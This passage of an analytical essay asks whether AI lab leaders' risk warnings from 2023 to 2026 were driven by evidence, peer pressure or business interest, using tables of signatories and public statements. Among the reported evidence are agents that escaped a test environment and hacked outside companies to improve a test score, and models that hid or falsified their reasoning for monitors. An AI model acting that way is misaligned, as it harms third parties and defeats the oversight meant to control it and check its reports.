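| OpenAI | Sold access to closed models | Signed | Yes | Yes |
| Google and Google DeepMind | Large company with closed models | Hassabis and other executives signed | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | Closed models, but a young company | Signed | Partly | Yes |
| Microsoft | Invested $13 billion in OpenAI | Two senior executives signed | Yes | Yes |
| Stability AI | Known for an openly released image generator | Signed | No | Yes |
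| Meta | Released language models openly | Did not sign | Yes | No |
| Hugging Face | Hosted other people's open models | Did not sign | Yes | No |
| Amazon | Large company selling computing power and AI services | Did not sign | No | No |
| Cohere | Small seller of language models | Chief executive called such worries "an absurd use of our time" | Yes | No |
| Elon Musk | About to launch a rival to OpenAI | Did not sign | Yes | No |

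Capture fits the table better than advertising does, though some of the cases it explains were easy to predict. The table has only ten rows, and several are debatable. Anthropic was barely two years old and might have suffered from expensive rules as much as Cohere. Amazon could have afforded any licence, yet CIO Dive found nobody from the company on the list. Hendrycks told Wong that leaders from Stability AI had signed, although the company was known for giving a model away. CAIS named no executives from Nvidia or IBM in its press release. Nvidia sold chips to nearly everyone in the table and stood to gain from any excitement about AI. IBM's absence is less surprising, since Montgomery had told senators that AI was just a tool, and by December Fortune (2023) placed IBM with Meta in the argument over open models, against Google and Microsoft.

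Musk fits the interest explanation closely. He signed the pause letter, which would have held OpenAI back for six months, and was soon reported to be backing a competitor to ChatGPT. Fortune (2023) noted that he then did not sign the CAIS statement, which would not have slowed any lab. But Musk had been warning about AI since 2014, longer than almost anyone who signed the statement, and it is unclear whether CAIS ever asked him to sign.

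Leaders who kept their models closed and signed the statements may have held their beliefs before they had a commercial interest in them. Sutskever had argued in 2016 that publishing everything would help unscrupulous people. Someone who believes that keeps his models private and signs statements about extinction, while someone who agrees with LeCun gives his models away and refuses to sign. Their companies then develop commercial interests that fit those beliefs. The signatures would look much the same whether executives chose their opinions to suit their businesses or the reverse, but Altman and Zuckerberg held their opinions first.

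Commercial interest is least able to explain who signed at the largest companies. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Sundar Pichai of Google had more duty than anyone to look after their shareholders, but apparently only people who worked for them signed. The Center for AI Safety's press release names neither man, and it surely would have if they had signed.

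## Did the warnings last when the politics changed?

In 2023 the lab leaders were warning governments that wanted to hear about the danger, but by early 2025 the American government no longer did. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office, and on 11 February his vice-president, JD Vance, told an international summit in Paris that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" rather than AI safety.

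Altman, Amodei and Hassabis still ran the same three labs, so their later statements can test explanations that all fit the 2023 warnings fairly well. If evidence had driven the warnings, they should have grown stronger as the models improved, whoever was president. A leader who had only been waiting for others to speak out with him should have gone quiet when his peers did, and one protecting his company should have told each government what it wanted to hear.

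### A bad year for warnings

Altman changed the most. In 2023 he had asked senators for a licensing agency. On 8 May 2025, at a Senate Commerce Committee hearing about winning the AI race, the committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, asked him how harmful it would be to copy Europe and make companies get approval before releasing AI. Altman said it would be "disastrous". This did not flatly contradict his earlier position, because he had wanted licences only for much stronger future models, and Cruz was describing stricter regulation. But Altman had an obvious chance to defend his old proposal and did not take it.

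A month later Altman published an essay called "The Gentle Singularity", which refers to the point at which AI surpasses human abilities and keeps accelerating. He later returned to the theme (Fortune, 2026). But in July 2025 he still told bankers at a Federal Reserve conference that losing control of AI was one of three things about it that scared him. As in 2023, he was franker with other audiences than with senators.

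Amodei kept warning of the dangers throughout 2025, even though the White House was hostile and his rival Sam Altman was writing about a "gentle singularity". He called the Paris summit a "missed opportunity" on the day Vance spoke there. Later that year he put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%, the top of the range he had given in October 2023. That autumn David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture through "fear-mongering".

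This counts against the view that lab leaders simply say what governments reward, but labs also have to appeal to customers. Kahn pointed out in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity* (2026) that Anthropic's safety work also made its models more reliable, which helped it sell to big companies. Amodei may have been gaining customers while losing favour in Washington.

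Hassabis hardly changed his position. In February 2025 he called for an international research centre for AGI, modelled on the physics laboratory CERN, and for inspectors like those who visit nuclear sites. In April he told TIME that AGI might be five to ten years away and that he was not sure society was ready. At Davos in January 2026 he told an interviewer he thought he would support a pause if every other company and country paused too. He had refused to sign the 2023 pause letter because it could not meet that condition.

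On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a new statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public supported it. Hinton and Bengio signed, but Altman, Amodei and Hassabis did not. It is unclear whether the institute asked each of them to sign, though they could have endorsed the ban without an invitation. They had now signed only one of three public statements, the one that would not have stopped their work.

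### New evidence in 2026

Amodei began 2026 with a 20,000-word essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. He gave it to reporters early, according to Axios' *Anthropic's warning to the world* (2026). "We are considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023," he wrote, as quoted in Futurism's *In Excelsis AI*. Kahn found that Amodei had described most of the essay's dangers for years, though he now described some in starker language or gave them earlier dates. Amodei expected AI as capable as all humans within two years.

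Evidence that AI is improving quickly should produce this sort of change, in which the dates move more than the list of dangers. His odds had not clearly moved either. In November, Amodei (2026) explained in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* why he distrusted fixed odds. He rejected the picture of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" and argued that the risk depended on what developers and governments did. Someone with that view could see the models become more dangerous and safety research improve, and still give the same number.

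Amodei still chose his words carefully. Mowshowitz complained in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that Amodei wrote about "autonomy" where he could have written that everyone might die, and that this made it easy for people who did not want to listen to ignore the warning.

The most alarming evidence arrived between April and July. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) gives the dates:

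- On 7 April Anthropic revealed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, had learned to find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades.
- On 4 June it disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of its internal code. It warned that AI might soon build its own successors without much human oversight, and called for a way to pause development worldwide.
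- On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, one of them the model-sharing site Hugging Face, to get a better score on a cybersecurity test.

In 2023 the lab leaders had seen very little sign of models getting out of control, and GPT-4 could not operate by itself. By 2026, AI agents had broken into other companies' computers without anyone asking them to.

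Altman's public statements that month were mixed. He said the singularity had arrived and would be "awesome for the world", according to ABC7 News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026), and he called the visions of some rival companies "quite terrifying", apparently meaning their warnings. But he called the Hugging Face incident the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and said it had forced OpenAI to pause training. On 29 July he told reporters at the Capitol that he and White House officials had discussed the "need to pace" AI as models grew more capable, Axios reported.

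Altman was speaking eight days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, so the natural explanation is that he was responding to the evidence. But politics had also changed, because the Trump administration had begun to decide which models companies could release. It had made Anthropic suspend two models for several weeks and forced OpenAI to delay part of a launch. A company that has just lost control of its release dates might prefer an agreed system for slowing down, even if it has seen no new danger. Altman had also softened before the break-in. In April, after two attacks on his home in one week, he wrote that "the fear and anxiety about AI is justified", according to Axios' *We've been warned* (2026).

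### The July letter

On 28 July employees of the leading labs published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", and soon more than 1,200 had signed. They warned that AI might begin to improve itself "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing AI development, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

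Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Amodei signed the letter, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Meta's, Shengjia Zhao. None of Meta's leaders had signed in 2023. Nolan does not name Altman or Hassabis among the prominent signatories, but Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

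The 2026 letter makes a specific request but does not mention extinction, whereas CAIS's 2023 statement warned of extinction without asking for anything in particular. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, thought the new letter's vagueness about the risk was deliberate and wise, because people could sign without agreeing on how bad things might get. Soares, whom he quotes, called it "softpedaling". Soares wrote that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapse, nobody would begin by saying that it could dramatically improve commutes.

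Three years earlier, the heads of these labs had refused to sign anything that mentioned stopping. Now one of them had signed a letter requesting the means to stop, and another had helped word it. They still would not slow down alone. According to the letter, competition discouraged every company and country from doing so.

The letter also gives some idea of how safe its signatories felt. A copy of the list from the first day, akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Almost a quarter withheld their names from a mild letter that two of their employers had endorsed. They may have feared their managers, or perhaps the public, since someone had attacked Altman's home that spring. Mowshowitz reproduces a rough count suggesting that about 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's. The difference is hard to interpret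 because people who were already worried were more likely to join Anthropic.

Krueger, who had proposed the 2023 extinction statement, told Nolan that many signatories probably had "just a general sense of uneasiness" with many causes. O'Callahan (2026), one of the Google signatories, wrote in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* that he was tired of people who saw hype or regulatory capture behind every such letter. He said everyone he knew who had signed was sincere. He suspected that the critics were afraid too, since it would be disturbing if people really believed things were this serious, and he added, "Well, we do and it is disturbing."

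### Coxon and his colleagues

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, also signed the July letter. On 8 September, he resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, were "gambling with our lives". According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he thought their safety work was real but inadequate given the pressure on the companies.

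Coxon then described what Kuran would call preference falsification. He wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", but that he heard the same people express fear in private. If he is right, the 2023 statement had not ended the habit, even among people who had signed it. This is one man's account of private conversations, and he did not name the executives, but two senior colleagues who still worked at Anthropic supported him within hours.

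One was Evan Hubinger, who leads research there on making AI behave as intended. He wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance above 10% within ten years, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). His figure is for extinction itself, unlike any number Amodei had given. The other, Samuel Marks, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are."

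Coxon also gave up equity by leaving Anthropic. He told Axios in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) that he had been there for four months and would have received his shares after two more. He argued that he therefore had nothing to gain by hyping the company, though he still owned shares in OpenAI. Even so, giving up the Anthropic shares is better evidence of sincerity than the chief executives' signatures in 2023, which required no comparable sacrifice.

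More than 100 million people saw Coxon's post. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compared it with two earlier resignations over safety. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about one million, though both posts made points similar to Coxon's. Lichtenberg thought Coxon's timing was better. By February and March 2026, most Americans had turned against new data centres, and by September politicians in both parties wanted to hear bad news about AI. In 2025, Altman had responded to a question from Cruz by calling prior approval disastrous. Cruz now said the risk was "scary as hell".

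More senior people had spoken before Coxon that month. A few days earlier, Altman had said that models were becoming superhuman at some things and that "we are just sailing in unknown waters", according to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026). Two days before Coxon resigned, Pachocki wrote in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that no lab had solved enough of the safety problem to keep going at maximum speed "for much longer". The politicians behind three state AI laws had gone further. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), they called on the labs to agree immediately on a common pace.

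### The same day again

About a week after Coxon resigned, Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wrote that he had become convinced "over the last few months" that investing in safety was not enough, and that companies had to slow down the improvement of their models. One of his two reasons was how fast AI had been advancing since roughly that summer. This is the clearest case of a lab leader saying that recent evidence had changed his mind. He reported no such change in July 2023, when he told the Senate that progress was following a trend he had known about for years.

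Staff were getting more worried too. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) describes debates inside the two companies, based on accounts that more than two dozen people gave in November. Many employees no longer believed that their most powerful unreleased models could be made safe to release, and some thought the companies should stop training new ones. Researchers said that the best models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Several employees thought executives were out of touch with how serious the risks had become, which is hard to reconcile with Marks's remark that the most senior people worry most. Perhaps executives are as frightened as he believes but don't act like it, and employees mainly see how they act.

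On 30 November, the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT's release, Amodei and Altman both published proposals to limit AI. Landymore (2026) reported in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Altman's came a few hours after Amodei's. There is no sign that anyone organised the two proposals, as CAIS had organised the statement of 30 May 2023. Altman may have wanted to respond to a competitor, or both men may have chosen the date because it was the anniversary.

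In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence could become relative to people. Altman wrote that he "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gave up humanity's control over its future, and that every frontier lab should be willing to promise the same. He had started a lab in 2015 believing that nobody could stop AI, but his new position makes sense only if the labs can stop one another. He also called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI", so his promise will not bind him until somebody decides that human control is at stake.

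Amodei was more specific, saying that for 14 days after training a model better than any before it, Anthropic would not use it for research on making its successors more capable. He also announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment with human intentions. The 14 days fell well short of the 60 to 90 he wanted governments to require, according to *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026).

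The mathematician Olle Häggström was scathing about the new offer. He had earlier compared the industry to a car doing 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, with Amodei proposing to slow to 50. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) said 85 was more accurate. If Anthropic trained six more generations of models, its waits would total only 12 weeks. Amodei called the wait an experiment and a "first small step".

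Investors did not seem to mind. Anthropic had sold shares to the public only that month, and Parekh noted that they were up about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement. One morning's trading is weak evidence of why a price moved, but Anthropic had given up some time but apparently no money.

| Period | Altman | Amodei | Hassabis |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to May 2025 | To senators: approval before release would be "disastrous" | After the Paris summit: a "missed opportunity" | To TIME: not sure society is ready for AGI |
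| June to December 2025 | In an essay: a "gentle" singularity; to bankers: loss of control is frightening | To Axios: 25% chance of things going "really, really badly" | Did not sign the October statement (nor did the others) |
| January to April 2026 | After attacks on his home: fear of AI "is justified" | In an essay: "considerably closer to real danger" than in 2023 | At Davos: would support a pause if everyone else paused |
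| July 2026 | To reporters: a "need to pace" AI | Signed the staff letter | Proposed that a standards body test models before launch |
| September to November 2026 | In a post: rather no superintelligence than loss of control | In two essays: companies must slow down; a 14-day wait | No comparable statement found |

### How 2026 differed from 2023

| | Spring 2023 | June to November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
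| Who spoke first | Altman, Hassabis and Anthropic, from January to March | Anthropic in June, then lab staff and Amodei in July |
| New evidence | Much better chatbots | Agents that broke out of a test and hacked companies; models that wrote most of a lab's code |
| Danger named in the joint text | Extinction | AI that nobody can understand or control |
| Request in the joint text | None beyond making the risk a priority | Tools for slowing development |
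| Signatories | More than 350, mostly professors | More than 1,200 lab employees |
| What speaking cost | Hinton left Google before he spoke freely | Hubinger and Marks spoke while employed; Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares |

The evidence explanation fits 2026 much better than 2023. The lab leaders had something new and frightening to point to that year, and within months two of them asked for limits they had previously avoided. The explanation fits 2025 poorly, because models had improved a great deal between Altman's two appearances before the Senate, yet he said less about their dangers at the second.

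Safety in numbers doesn't explain why Amodei kept warning when few of his peers would. It better explains how employees behaved. About a quarter of the July signatories hid their names, Coxon described colleagues who kept their fears private, and two of them spoke up within hours of his resignation. This fits what Lila Ibrahim's signature suggested about 2023, that people below the top needed others to join them more than their bosses did.

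Altman's 2025 testimony and his support for pacing once the White House had begun to hold models back are what we would expect from a man who tells governments what they want to hear. Amodei's conduct in 2025 doesn't fit that explanation. The explanation also gives no clear prediction for September 2026, when both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, as Huamani (2026) noted in *‘Gambling with our lives’*. A warning might scare off investors or persuade them that the product is powerful, so critics could have called either silence or alarm self-interested.

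Three people are too few to support a firm conclusion. In 2025 the White House lost interest in AI risk at about the same time as Altman's peers became quieter, so his silence could have followed either change. The possible causes are also hard to separate in the summer of 2026, when the break-in, the government's new controls and the public's growing dislike of AI all came within a few months of each other. Only Amodei in 2025 clearly spoke against both his peers and his government, and that may have been stubbornness. The three men also follow one another closely, and they give so many interviews that a critic could find a quotation to fit almost any theory.

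The public record may also be missing important evidence. In his September essay, Pachocki wrote that one night in "mid-2023" he and a colleague at OpenAI saw the first results that convinced them they could train models to reason at length. They stayed at the office, trying to take in that they would see machines "meaningfully smarter than ourselves" in their lifetimes, and wondering how to alert people. OpenAI did not release such a model until September 2024. Pachocki does not give the month, so it is impossible to tell whether Altman could have known about those results when he signed the extinction statement on 30 May.
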